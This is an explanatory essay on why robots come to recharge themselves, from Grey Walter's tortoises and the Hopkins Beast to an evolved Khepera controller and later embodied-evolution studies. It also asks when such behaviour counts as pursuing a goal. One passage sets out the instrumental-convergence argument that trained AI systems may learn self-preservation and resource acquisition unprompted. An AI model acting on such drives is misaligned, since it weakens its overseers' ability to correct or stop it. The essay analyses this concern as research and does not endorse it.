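# Self-Maintenance as an Unprogrammed Behaviour: Why a Trained Robot Returns to Its Charger, and What Follows for Power-Seeking

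## Robots that recharge themselves, and what needs explaining

When a mobile robot's battery runs low, the robot stops work, drives to a charger, waits until the battery is full and goes back to work. Recharging is the simplest case of self-maintenance, which means behaviour that keeps a machine able to go on acting. Most robots recharge because an engineer programmed them to. But a robot that learns its behaviour can come to recharge without being programmed to, even if nothing in its training directly rewards recharging. Some researchers see this as a small version of a larger worry, that an AI system trained for one task could learn to preserve itself and gather resources without anyone asking it to.

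Engineers built self-charging robots long before robots could learn much. Those machines are a good starting point because we can say fairly exactly where their recharging behaviour came from.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949, according to UWE's *The Grey Walter Online Archive*. His technician, Bunny Warren, built six more in 1951. People called them tortoises because of their shells. Walter wanted to find out how much animal-like behaviour he could get from very few parts. *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) lists two sensors, two "nerve cells" (valve amplifiers) and two motors, one for driving and one for steering. One sensor was a photocell that turned with the steering, and the other was a switch that closed when the shell bumped into something.

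Boden's *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* describes three motor settings that produced most of the tortoise's behaviour. In the dark, the steering motor ran at full speed and the driving motor at half, so the tortoise looped about the room. In moderate light, the steering motor stopped and the driving motor ran at full speed, so the tortoise moved towards the light. In strong light, the steering motor started again at half speed and the tortoise swerved away.

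Recharging resulted from a defect in this arrangement. Holland explains in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003) that the amplifiers lost gain as the batteries ran down, so a lamp that repelled a freshly charged tortoise no longer repelled one with a weak battery. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a charger inside a hutch. A tortoise with a full battery swerved away at the entrance, but one with a weak battery drove in. The charging circuit held it still until the battery was full, and then the lamp drove it out again.

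A rough formula makes the trick clearer. Let the lamp have strength P and the amplifier gain g, and let the swerve begin once the amplified signal passes a fixed threshold T. Light weakens with the square of the distance, so the swerve begins at the distance d for which gP/d² = T, which gives d = √(gP/T). If the gain falls to a quarter of its fresh value, d halves. Sooner or later d is shorter than the distance from the lamp to the charging point, and nothing keeps the tortoise out. Real valves are messier than this, but the formula contains no term for "battery low" and neither does Walter's parts list. (By the same reasoning a weak tortoise would also notice the lamp only from closer by, which cannot have helped.)

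Holland went through the surviving papers and photographs and found no record that the tortoises' full recharging cycle ever ran with complete success. Walter himself conceded that, left alone, "a majority of the creatures would perish by the wayside". In the usual story, told in Carnegie Mellon's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*, the tortoises dance near the lit hutch until the battery runs low and then go in. The commentary to a BBC newsreel of about 1950 also has Elsie running home when its batteries fail. The film ends with a straight dash for the hutch, but Holland thinks someone had almost certainly disabled the steering to get that shot. The lamp later set the hutch on fire. The replacement hutch also had a lamp, but nobody ever fitted it with a charger.

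Some of Walter's long-exposure photographs of tortoises carrying candles are better evidence. Two of them trace Elsie's path into the lit hutch from different sides, but they don't show the state of its battery. Another supposedly shows a tortoise keeping its distance from a bright lamp, but Holland could not tell whether the swerve response, which the recharging cycle depends on, was at work. Walter seems to deserve credit for a machine that sought light reliably enough, and for an ingenious recharging design that he may never have got to run properly.

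### The Hopkins Beast and the robot vacuum

The next well-known robots were much less subtle and worked much better. In the early 1960s, a group at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland built two robots that roamed the laboratory's hallways and plugged themselves into wall outlets. The press called the second one the Beast.

Johns Hopkins APL's *The Mobile Automaton* (1962) describes the first model and states the rule that once its battery charge falls to a set level, the robot tries to plug into the next outlet it meets. It felt its way along the wall with a probe arm. When switches on the arm met the outline of an outlet's cover plate, the robot stopped and pushed two prongs into the socket. If current flowed, it stayed until a meter showed enough charge; otherwise it pulled out and looked for another outlet. The first model once ran on its own for 21 hours,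 charging about 25 times from four outlets, or roughly once every 50 minutes.

Neither robot contained a computer. Ronald McConnell, who worked on the Beast as a student engineer, recalled in letters of 2008, printed in *1962-5 – Hopkins Beast Autonomous Robot Mod II*, that its logic circuits were built by hand and connected with patch cables to set the behaviour. The battery lasted about three hours, and the longest run lasted about 40 hours, until a mechanical fault ended it. According to figures on the same page, the robot spent 1,669 of its 1,929 running hours charging, or about 87 per cent. In *A Visit With Mod II* (1964), a reporter for *Mechanix Illustrated* watched it plug in for what should have been a 40-minute charge, went to the cafeteria, and came back to find that it had left early and was bumbling about the corridor with some malfunction.

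Unlike the circuit in the tortoise Elsie, the Beast's circuitry had a distinct state for low charge. A battery reading normally switched this state on, but according to McConnell's letters, the engineers could also switch it on by sending a radio command that amounted to "You are hungry" when the Beast was not.

Robot vacuum cleaners follow the Beast's pattern. The maker's software reads the battery level and, below some threshold, stops the cleaning and steers for the dock. (McConnell remembered that the floor-polish company Johnson Wax visited the Hopkins group to ask about a robot floor cleaner, some forty years before such robots were common.) The only new feature that matters here is that the vacuum has a job, while the Hopkins robots only had to survive in the hallways.

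### Three senses of "not explicitly programmed"

An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, so that its actions partly determine what it senses next. All the robots above are agents in this sense. A policy is the rule, written or learned, by which an agent picks an action in each situation. One could almost read the first Hopkins robot's policy from its wiring. A logic network turned 17 on-off inputs into six on-off outputs, which determined everything the robot did.

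Training replaces the engineer's wiring with a procedure that runs the agent, scores what happens and changes the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In reinforcement learning, one kind of training, the agent receives a number called a reward at each step, and the training process uses these rewards to adjust the policy. A robot that carries parcels around a warehouse might receive 1 whenever it delivers a parcel and 0 otherwise. Artificial evolution, another kind, works on a population of controllers, the programs or circuits that carry the policies. It uses a fitness function, such as the number of parcels delivered in an hour, to select which controllers to copy, with small random changes, into the next generation.

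Suppose the parcel robot recharges and someone remarks that nobody programmed it to. This could mean that the robot has no rule for recharging when its battery is low, that no reward or fitness score was given for recharging, or that the designers did not expect it. The machines described so far show that one of these claims can be true while another is false, though people often confuse them.

The tortoises meet the no-rule sense, although the charging circuit did respond to a full battery, but only once the tortoise was already inside. They also meet the no-score sense, but only trivially, because the recharging did not come from training and there was no score of any kind. They don't meet the last sense, because Walter knew what the falling gain would do and placed the lamp and charger to exploit it. He was surprised, however, by how a tortoise behaved in front of a mirror. He had wired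 in a pilot light to show when the steering motor was running, and the tortoise flickered and jigged at its own reflection because the light went off whenever the tortoise detected it and came back on when it no longer did.

Both behaviours are emergent, in the sense that they arise from the interaction of parts and surroundings, none of which specifies the behaviour by itself. Walter planned one and discovered the other by accident, so "emergent" here does not mean "unexpected", although people often use it that way.

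The Beast and the robot vacuum recharge because their designers gave them an explicit rule to do so. Nobody scored them for recharging, but only because the rule did not come from training.

The no-score sense is therefore meaningful only for the trained robot, whose score counts parcels and has no term for charging. Charging still affects the score, since a robot with a flat battery delivers nothing. The standard example is a robot whose controller evolved in a laboratory in 1996. The absence of a rule and of a direct reward for charging are facts about such a robot and its training. Whether anyone foresaw the result depends on the observers, and the same policy could surprise some people and not others. Whether people expect the behaviour matters for safety, because they do not guard against what they do not expect, but it does not explain where the behaviour comes from.

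### Goals, and the wider concern

We might naturally say that the parcel robot recharges in order to deliver more parcels, which describes it as having goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. If the robot's final goal is to deliver parcels, keeping its battery charged is an instrumental goal. Elizabeth Hall, in *Machine 'Thinks' for Itself* (1964), called survival the Beast's sole purpose. On that description, keeping the battery charged would be very nearly the Beast's final goal.

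It is less clear whose purpose this was. Hall also wrote that the Beast "eats" when it gets hungry and "panics" when in trouble, but readers need not take these words literally. The tortoises show more clearly that behaviour can mislead. When Elsie's battery was low, its circuit would steer it into the second hutch, which had a lamp but no charger, just as it would into the first. The two trips would look the same from across the room, though the second would not recharge the battery. Walter was aware of the general difficulty. He calculated that a brain of two cells could be in seven different states, but that an observer could identify only four of them by watching. One would have to interfere with the connections to tell the other three apart. The trained robot raises two questions, the first of which is when recharging amounts to pursuing a goal and what sort of interference would show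 it.

The second question is why training would produce a lasting tendency of this kind. The Beast kept looking for outlets because engineers had wired it to, but nothing guarantees that a trained policy will do the same. Training can produce recharging only through its effect on a score that does not count recharging itself, and the behaviour may or may not persist when circumstances change and charging no longer helps with the parcels.

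Interest in these answers outside robotics goes back to two papers. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took steps to prevent it. They would seek resources, he wrote in a passage quoted in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, because "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources", meaning space, time, matter and free energy. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom named the general claim instrumental convergence. It holds that certain means, including self-preservation and resource acquisition, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. Later work tried to turn this claim into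 theorems.

According to Arbital, convergence holds for most goals by default, with exceptions, and does not require an agent to have a separate drive towards the means. People buy plane tickets to get somewhere, without any urge to own tickets. Likewise, the parcel robot would not need to value electricity for its own sake in order to recharge.

The argument also may not fit the robot, because Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind agents that can work out what their actions lead to, and a robot with a simple trained policy may work out nothing at all. Arbital allows for another route, in which a system happens to do better with more resources and training then reinforces the behaviour that accompanied them. This is the more likely way for a robot to learn to use its charger. It is less obvious that the same route leads to acquiring resources without limit, since a battery eventually fills up,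 unlike a stock of matter or computing power.

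## An experiment in which recharging evolved without being scored

The laboratory robot of 1996 comes from *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, by Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada, who did the work at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. Researchers who evolved robot controllers usually wrote the behaviour they wanted into the fitness function. Floreano and Mondada thought that a simpler fitness function could produce more complicated behaviour if the robot had a richer body and richer surroundings. To test this, they built a charger, left it out of the fitness function, and observed whether the robot would come to use it.

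Floreano had already seen something similar in simulation. He had evolved agents that could eat the food they found, but only at a nest, and scored them by the amount they ate. The agents began visiting the nest regularly, although the visits themselves earned no score.

### The robot, the arena and the score

The robot, a Khepera, was a disc 55 mm across and 30 mm high, with two motorised wheels. Eight infrared sensors around its body detected obstacles up to 4 or 5 cm away, and two of them also measured the surrounding light. A sensor on its underside distinguished black floor from grey.

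The arena measured 40 by 45 cm and had walls but no obstacles. The only light came from a 25 cm tower in one corner, which held 15 small lamps. A black patch on the floor under the tower, about 8 cm in radius, stood in for a charger. The battery was simulated because Khepera's real one lasted about 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge, and the experimenters estimated that a full run with it would have taken about six years. The simulated battery lasted 50 steps of 380 milliseconds, or about 20 seconds, and became full the instant the robot passed over the black patch. A robot's "life" ended when its battery ran out or after 150 steps, whichever came first.

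A small neural network drove the wheels. Each unit multiplied its inputs by weights, added the results, and passed on a number between 0 and 1. Twelve inputs (eight for obstacles, two for light, one for the floor and one for the battery level) fed five "hidden" units, which fed two output units that set the wheel speeds. The hidden units also received their own activity from the previous step, which gave the network a short memory. The weights and the units' thresholds, 102 numbers in all, determined how the network responded to its inputs.

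Each generation had 100 sets of those numbers, and the first generation's sets were random. A workstation tested each set in turn on the same physical robot and recorded the set's score. It then copied the sets roughly in proportion to their scores, swapped parts between some pairs and made small random changes. Between lives, the wheels turned at random speeds for five seconds so that a new network did not start where the last one had stopped. The numbers never changed during a life, so no individual network learned to recharge.

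The score for one step was

V(1 − i),

where V is the average speed of the two wheels and i is the reading of whichever obstacle sensor is most active. Both run from 0 to 1, so the score is high when the wheels turn fast and nothing is close. The workstation added up the scores over a life and divided the total by 150, however short the life had been. Steps on the black patch earned nothing. That last rule turned out to matter little, since the robot was so close to the walls there that the formula gave almost zero anyway.

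### Why recharging pays

Floreano and Mondada calculated that the best achievable score in this arena was about 0.7, because no robot could maintain full speed and stay clear of the walls all the time. Suppose a robot earns 0.7 on every step that counts. If it never finds the charger, it runs for 50 steps and scores 0.7 × 50/150, or about 0.23. If it runs for all 150 steps, it can score up to 0.7, less whatever it loses while standing on the charger. In a companion paper, *Evolution of neural control structures*, Mondada and Floreano put the evolved robot's time away from the charger at about 90 per cent, which would lower the maximum score to 0.63.

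| Behaviour | Steps lived | Steps that earn credit | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never touches the charger | 50 | 50 | 0.23 |
| Crosses it once by luck, at step 25 | about 75 | about 75 | 0.35 |
| Recharges regularly, 10% of life on the charger | 150 | 135 | 0.63 |
| Stays on the charger throughout | 150 | 0 | 0 |

The second row suggests how the behaviour could get started. A network could gain from the charger without any skill at homing. One lucky crossing at step 25 gave back the 25 steps already used, and the extra credit made the network more likely to be copied. A slight tendency to drift towards the light would make such crossings more common, and selection could build on that.

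The last row shows that the score did not reward survival as such. A robot parked on the black patch would live as long as any robot could but score nothing, less than a robot that ignored the charger. Living longer raised the score only because it gave a robot more time for fast, unobstructed movement.

The result also depended on dividing each robot's total by 150. If the workstation had divided by the number of steps the robot lived, a robot that ran well for 50 steps and died would have scored 0.7, and one that recharged would have scored slightly less, because its steps on the charger scored nothing. Recharging would then have had no advantage, even though the formula V(1 − i) was the same. The score did not directly reward using the charger, but dividing by 150 rewarded a longer active life.

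By the same arithmetic, a robot should probably recharge as late as it can while still reaching the charger. A visit restores only the charge already used, so a visit after 45 steps restores nine times as much as one after five.

### What evolved

The experimenters left the robot in its dark room for ten days and 240 generations, going in only to replace blown lamps. A generation took about 45 minutes at first and longer as the robots lived longer. The average and best scores rose steadily, and Mondada and Floreano report that the best robots were reaching the 150-step limit after 150 generations. Over roughly the last 90 generations, the best robots also spent less time on the charger.

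Those curves could not show how the robots were doing it, so Floreano and Mondada tested the best network of the last generation in detail, tracking the robot's position with a laser system. The robot started on the charger, left quickly, crossed the arena in long, nearly straight runs, and turned sharply at the walls. It generally made three or four such turns before heading for the charger. It came back when the battery level was about 0.1, five steps or just under two seconds from empty. It stayed only long enough to turn round, then left again.

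Published figures for this margin differ slightly. *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a later review, gives two or three steps of remaining charge on arrival. *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* gives about 2 per cent, which is a single step. All of these figures leave the robot very little charge to spare, and the reason is not obvious. Late visits are worth more, but returning with 15 steps to spare instead of five would add at most one visit in a whole life, so the extra safety seems to have little downside. Perhaps the robot never needed it, because it could reach the charger from anywhere in the arena in a few seconds.

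In the clearest test, the experimenters put the robot at four places equally far from the charger, once with a full battery and once with the level at 0.12, enough for six steps at most. The robot avoided the black patch every time when its battery was full, but drove straight there when it was nearly empty. Since the starting places were the same, the difference must have come from the battery reading.

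Switching off the lamps showed that the robot steered by their light. Without it, the robot still crossed the arena and turned at the walls, though along more curved paths, but it spent its last 18 steps circling in the middle of the floor. Floreano and Mondada read this as a probable search for the missing light. Eighteen steps is 36 per cent of a full charge, and they concluded that the robot's behaviour starts to change when about a third of its charge remains, well before it reaches the charger. This fits the companion paper's finding that the critical charge level varied with the robot's position.

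Once the robot had found the charger, it always returned to it many times, by different routes. When it started from rest, though, it missed the charger from a few positions and directions, usually by a few millimetres and at most by 3 cm. It could reach the charger from the same places if it was already moving when it passed through them, because the network's memory was then in a different state.

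A rough comparison suggests that the scoring formula alone determined rather little of this behaviour. In preliminary runs for an earlier experiment, the same researchers had used exactly the same formula, V(1 − i), in a maze with no charger and no battery. Those robots drove in circles just small enough to fit the widest part of the maze, which maximised speed and avoided the walls. The researchers didn't want this, so they added a term that penalised turning. They removed the term for the charger experiment, and the robot drove nearly straight anyway. The maze robot also had a simpler network and fewer sensors, so the surroundings weren't the only difference between the two experiments.

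### A hidden unit that rose as the battery fell

Walter's tortoise, Elsie, had no part that represented a low battery, whereas engineers built one into the Hopkins Beast. The evolved network falls somewhere between the two, because its builders gave it a battery reading but no threshold and no instructions for using the reading.

Floreano and Mondada recorded the activity of the five hidden units while the robot moved about. One unit, which they labelled v_h4, had low activity except for brief changes after turns. When the battery reached the critical level, the unit's activity began to rise and kept rising until the robot reached the charger. Two other units were highly active nearly all the time except near a wall, so they seemed to be involved in ordinary driving and wall avoidance.

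The same unit's activity also varied with the robot's position. The experimenters fixed the signals from the network's memory at their average values, placed the robot at regularly spaced points, and took one reading at each. They did this with a full and a low battery, and with the robot facing towards and away from the light. Plotted over the floor, the readings of v_h4 formed something like a map of the arena. With the robot facing away from the light, the contours were arranged regularly around the charger. With the robot facing the light, the pattern was quite different, with a sort of gateway in front of the charger where the robot usually came in. Floreano and Mondada compared this to "place cells" in the rat's hippocampus, which fire when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings, but said the similarity was only functional.

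In these maps, however, the battery level hardly affected the unit. According to the 1996 paper, v_h4 does both jobs, but each kind of measurement hides one of them. The maps hide the battery signal, on this account, because it builds up through the network's memory, which was frozen for the readings. This is hard to reconcile with the 1998 review, which says that the charge level "is integrated elsewhere in the neural network".

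I would not put much weight on the first paper's claim that the unit is "responsible" for recharging. The recordings show that its activity rose as the robot headed home. Showing that it caused the homing would require holding its activity low and checking whether a robot with a weak battery still went to the charger, and neither paper reports doing this. The one intervention on the wiring cut all the memory connections, after which the robot could not even navigate properly. That result shows that the memory mattered, but it is little evidence about any single unit.

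### What the experimenters supplied

Floreano and Mondada gave the robot no rule for recharging and no points for doing it, but they gave it nearly everything else that recharging requires. The network received the battery level as an input. The only lamp in the room stood over the charger and served as a beacon, and the floor sensor's reading changed only on the charger. To recharge, the robot only had to get there. They report no run without the battery sensor or with the lamp in a neutral place from the start, so we can't say how much the result depended on each.

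The size of the arena probably mattered too. The black patch covered about 50 of the arena's 1,800 square centimetres, or just under 3 per cent. Mondada and Floreano give Khepera's highest permitted speed as 8 cm a second, so a robot could travel up to 160 cm on one charge, four times the arena's width. With 100 networks in each generation, each starting from a new place, a few were likely to cross the patch by luck. Recharging could not have evolved without such accidents, because selection can only copy behaviour that has already occurred.

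Floreano and Mondada repeated the experiment from different random starting weights and reached comparable performance in 150 generations. But when they put small round obstacles in the arena from the beginning, the robot did not learn to reach the charger regularly. In another run, they added the obstacles only after homing had evolved. That run lasted almost 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and even the best robots reached the charger from only a very few starting positions. Floreano and Mondada thought this raised a serious question about whether the method would scale, and suggested that robots able to learn during their lives might do better.

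So an incentive to recharge was not enough by itself. With the obstacles present, a longer life still meant a higher score, but recharging mostly failed to appear. The argument that training will produce recharging because recharging would help therefore needs a further premise, that training can discover the behaviour.

Floreano and Mondada described homing and the other behaviours as "sub-goals created by the agent itself". In their later review, they put the word "goal" in quotation marks. Whether the word applies to the robot is a separate question from how the behaviour arose.

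### Moving the light

In a follow-up, Floreano took the best individual of generation 240 and tested how it behaved when its surroundings changed. In one test the charger no longer worked. The robot arrived with little energy left and moved about over the black patch until the battery ran out. In another test the charger worked, but Floreano had moved the light to a different corner. The robot drove to the light, circled there in wider loops and ran out of energy, although the charger was elsewhere in the same small arena.

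The second result resembles Elsie's behaviour at the hutch when it had a lamp but no charger. Under its training conditions, the robot appeared to be going to the charger, but it was at least partly going to the light, which had always been in the same place as the charger during evolution. Floreano thought the wide loops were probably an active search for the black floor, which is plausible because the floor sensor gave a different reading in each test. But the search stayed near the light, and the robot could not revise the association because its weights were fixed for life.

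The population could change, however. Floreano restarted evolution from generation 240 with the light in each of the three other corners and let each run continue for 80 generations. Scores fell at first, though not dramatically. In the slowest cases it took about 20 generations, compared with the original 240, to produce an individual as good as the best one in the original layout. Scores recovered fastest when the light was in the corner diagonally opposite the charger. Floreano's explanation is that the network then only has to reverse its steering, which requires changing a few weights, whereas a quarter turn requires changing many. He did not check this against the weights.

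He then returned one of the slower populations to the original layout for 30 generations. The best individuals lost very little, so re-adaptation had not erased the earlier behaviour, but the population's average no longer improved. Floreano attributed the quick recovery to variety in generation 240, which still contained networks that had performed less well under the old layout but happened to suit a new one. Another 80 generations of selection had probably removed much of that variety, and he did not expect this kind of evolution to keep adapting indefinitely.

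### Evolution without a fitness function

At the end of the 1996 paper, Floreano and Mondada suggested dropping the fitness function and simply copying the individuals that lived longest. Later researchers took up the first idea. In *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents*, Bredeche and Montanier (2010) described a way of evolving a group of robots that relies on an "implicit fitness function hidden in the environment". They and their colleagues later gave a longer account in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*.

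The experiment used a method called mEDEA, in which each robot carries a genome, the list of numbers that defines its network, and broadcasts it to any robot close by. After a fixed time, every robot deletes its own genome, picks one at random from those it has received, and makes small random changes to it. A robot that has received none stands still until it gets one from a passing robot. No one scores the robots. A genome spreads if the robots carrying it meet many others, which they can't do with an empty battery.

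Bredeche and colleagues tried this on 100 simulated robots. For the first 75 generations, the robots needed no energy. After that, each robot used one unit of energy per step in each 400-step generation and stopped if it ran out. Food items worth 100 units each lay around the arena, and a robot could store up to 400 units. Eaten food grew back more slowly when more robots were active, up to ten times more slowly when all 100 were running. The robots had sensors for their own energy level and for the direction and distance of the nearest food.

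The number of active robots dropped after the change, then quickly recovered. The population died out in three of 100 repetitions. The average robot ended up gathering about as much energy as it spent, and under certain conditions some of the evolved robots drove towards food they detected. Without a score, it is hard to tell whether later genomes were better than earlier ones, so Bredeche and colleagues ran more than 1,000 contests. In each, they took ten genomes from different generations, gave ten copies of each to the 100 robots, switched off the random changes and let the copying run. Genomes from later generations tended to take over more of the robots.

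This is good evidence that feeding can evolve with no fitness function, but it isn't quite the experiment that Floreano and Mondada had proposed. Under mEDEA, long life alone doesn't spread a genome, because a robot that sat safely beside a food supply and met no other robots would leave no copies. Bredeche and colleagues suggest that a robot that spends time gathering extra food may meet fewer others. Running out of energy also didn't remove a robot permanently, since the simulation refilled it at the end of the generation to wait for a new genome.

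The physical trials used up to 20 small e-puck robots and did not involve foraging. The robots could sense the position of a "sun" that supplied no energy, and they often came to gather there, apparently because it made a good meeting place. The evidence that recharging can evolve without a fitness function therefore comes from simulation.

The behaviour such evolution favours also depends on how it affects others. Montanier and Bredeche studied a case where the whole population would die out if its members took too much energy. Restraint could evolve under some assumptions about how closely related the genomes were.

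### The Cyber Rodents

Kenji Doya, Eiji Uchibe and their colleagues in Japan designed robots from the start to find energy. The robots, called Cyber Rodents, were 22 cm long and could capture battery packs from the floor and exchange "genes" (controller settings) by infrared. Doya described them as a platform for studying what an agent needs when it must preserve and reproduce itself.

*i rodent*, a visitor's report in MIT Technology Review, describes some of the robots foraging for fresh batteries while another just sits there. Doya called the idle robot lazy because it spent no energy to get a reward, and the reporter thought it probably wouldn't last long. According to the report, the researchers rewarded the robots for achieving simple goals. If capturing a battery was one of those goals, the foraging is less striking than the Khepera result, because the robots were directly rewarded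 for what they learned.

According to its web page, the same group, OIST's *Adaptive Systems Group* in Okinawa, now studies how different rewards themselves evolve among simulated agents whose survival and reproduction depend on their energy. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), for example, simulated prey gain one unit of energy for each item of food, lose energy by moving and by staying alive, and die if their energy falls below zero. Their chance of reproducing also depends on their energy. During their lives, the agents learn from rewards for things such as eating, and evolution sets the weight of each reward.

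Energy matters more for the prey than it did for Khepera, because the amount a prey agent stores directly affects how many offspring it has. Khepera's charge mattered only because it allowed more movement. An agent can also end up with a reward for eating that no designer chose, and then learn from that reward to find food.

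## When behaviour counts as pursuing a goal

Suppose three robots like Khepera operate in the same arena, which has a lamp over the charger, and each has the task of driving fast and clear of the walls. The first follows a fixed rule to drive towards the light when its battery reading drops below a third. The second has a trained network, like the one that evolved in Lausanne, which turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. The third has a planner that uses a model of the arena and a description of the task to predict the result of each course of action. It predicts that an empty battery would end the driving, so the robot goes to the charger.

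With suitable settings, the rule, the planner and the network could all make the same trips at the same times, and an observer could not tell them apart. Most people would still say that the planner recharges in order to keep driving, but would hesitate to say the same of the rule. It is harder to decide whether the network recharges for that purpose.

### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argued that prediction settles such questions. He described three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe given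 its situation, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett held that if this strategy reliably predicts a great deal of a thing's behaviour, the thing really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

This could make everything count as pursuing a goal. Dennett's own example was the lectern he was speaking from. Crediting it with a desire to stay at the centre of the civilised world correctly predicts that it will stay put. He excluded the lectern because we already knew it wouldn't move, so the desire added no predictive power. He included the thermostat, as the most degenerate case worth discussing.

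Robert Nozick raised a harder objection: Martians clever enough to predict every particle on Wall Street would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to people, so perhaps these exist only from the viewpoint of a less clever observer. Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different finger movements and vocal vibrations, and the market will respond in much the same way to all of them. He said that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

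That reply helps with people but does little to exclude the thermostat. Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter standard, which he called the unity condition. It lets us attribute wants and thoughts only when doing so groups together episodes that no simpler description would group. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. The movement feeds it, but one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement cover every case, so saying that it wants food adds nothing. Saying so can add something for an animal that gets food in many ways, in response to many different signs, because its episodes may have nothing in common except that each was a way of getting food.

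By Bennett's standard, a robot following the fixed rule has no goal, because "low reading, drive to the light" explains all its trips. This standard seems better than Dennett's, at least for robots. It is also easier to apply, because we know to look for variety in the situations and in the responses.

### The blue-minimizing robot

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* also argues against reading goals into behaviour. It describes a robot that rolls forward, scans the scene with its camera and fires a laser at anything blue enough. Observers would say that it exists to rid the world of blue objects. When a projector casts a blue hologram in front of it, the robot shoots the hologram repeatedly and leaves the grey projector alone. When someone fits it with a lens that inverts colours, it doesn't try to prevent this or correct for it, and starts shooting yellow things. Alexander concluded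 that the robot "is a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If anyone had the goal of eliminating blue objects, it was whoever built the robot.

The best reply came from a commenter who had written about control theory. He argued that running a program no more rules out having a goal than being made of atoms does. Likewise, explaining how rainbows form does not show that they don't exist. In its normal surroundings, the robot acts as a control system that holds the number of blue objects at zero, and the hologram is a disturbance that it cannot control.

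Alexander answered that a goal should stay the same when the context changes. A robot that really had the goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from turning it into a car builder, since otherwise more terrorists would survive. The commenter thought Alexander was describing the ability to reflect on one's goals, which is much more than having a goal and which the blue robot plainly lacks.

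The commenter is right that having a program doesn't settle whether a system pursues a goal, because the planner at the charger is a program too. Alexander's demand for resistance to hackers also seems too strong, since a planner couldn't resist hackers if its model covered only the arena. But he is right about what matters most here, which is that "it shoots what looks blue" and "it reduces the amount of blue" predict the same behaviour in ordinary rooms but different behaviour in a room with a projector. We can therefore test which description holds by changing the room.

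### Four tests at the charger

We can make four similar changes to the charger setup. We can move the charger and leave the lamp where it was. We can add another energy source, such as an unlit charging patch closer to where the robot usually drives. We can make charge useless by powering the robot through a cable, while the battery reading still falls and the charger still restores it. And we can change the task so that only reaching the far corner counts, which the robot can do on its remaining charge.

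| Change | Fixed rule | Trained network | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the charger, leave the lamp | Drives to the lamp and runs out | Probably the same, if the light was its only guide in training | Looks for the charger and drives to it |
| Add another energy source | Ignores it | Probably ignores it, unless training included one | Uses whichever source costs less driving |
| Make charge useless | Still goes when the reading is low | Probably still goes | Stops going |
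| Change the task | Recharges as before | Recharges as before until someone retrains it | Recharges only if the new task needs it |

Moving the charger and adding a source show whether the robot is after charge or only light, but not why it is after charge. A planner that wanted a full battery for its own sake would also find the moved charger and use the nearer source, but it would keep charging on the cable and turn back from the far corner to top up. A robot that recharges in order to drive passes all four tests, one with charge as its final goal passes only the first two, and a reflex fails all four. The useless-charge test is not enough on its own, because a reflex and a robot with charge as its final goal both keep going to the charger.

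The planner passes only if it can find out what has changed. If nobody tells it about the cable, it will keep recharging too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that behavioural measures in general have this limitation, because an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal.

### What the evolved robot would do

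Only one of the four tests was run on the evolved robot, in a slightly different form. Floreano moved the lamp instead of the charger, which separates them just as well, and the robot ran out of energy near the lamp.

The test was fair because the floor sensor and the battery reading both gave the robot evidence of the change. A planner would have concluded that the charger was elsewhere and searched the rest of the very small arena.

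In the useless-charge test, the robot would have all the energy it needed and the charger would still work. Nobody ran this test, offered the robot a second source of energy or gave it a new task. Floreano did switch off the recharging, but that was a different test, because the robot still needed charge and died without it.

We can work out much of what the robot would do under these three changes from its inputs. If a cable supplied the power and the battery reading changed as usual, the network would receive the same inputs as before, so the robot would still go to the charger. The robot had no sensor that could detect an unlit patch from a distance, so it would find one only by driving over it. It also had no input for the task, so if we changed the task, it would drive and recharge as before until selection changed its successors.

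These predicted failures reflect the limits of the sensors as much as those of the network, since a planner with only the same twelve inputs could not detect the cable or the new task either. The moved lamp therefore provides most of the evidence, and it suggests that the robot heads for the light when its battery is low.

### Did the robot set its own sub-goals?

Floreano and Mondada wrote that the robot itself created homing and its other sub-goals to maximise the fitness function. They also denied that stimulus and reaction could fully explain its behaviour, because an internal map of the arena came between the two and reflected "the goals defined by the robot itself". In the follow-up, Floreano described the robot's abilities as sub-goals serving the final goal in the fitness function.

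Part of this is right. The network's memory made the behaviour more than a simple reflex, and the robot's varied routes home shared no single pattern of wheel movements. That partly meets Bennett's condition.

It does worse on the input side. Every trip home involved a low battery and the light of the same lamp, so "steer to the light when low" describes the trips as well as "get charge" does. Bennett allows for error. An animal that snaps at a fly-sized piece of bark may still want flies, because its situation resembles ones in which snapping would feed it. One could excuse the robot under the moved lamp in the same way, but then the claim that it wanted charge would rest on the ordinary trips alone, which fit both descriptions equally well.

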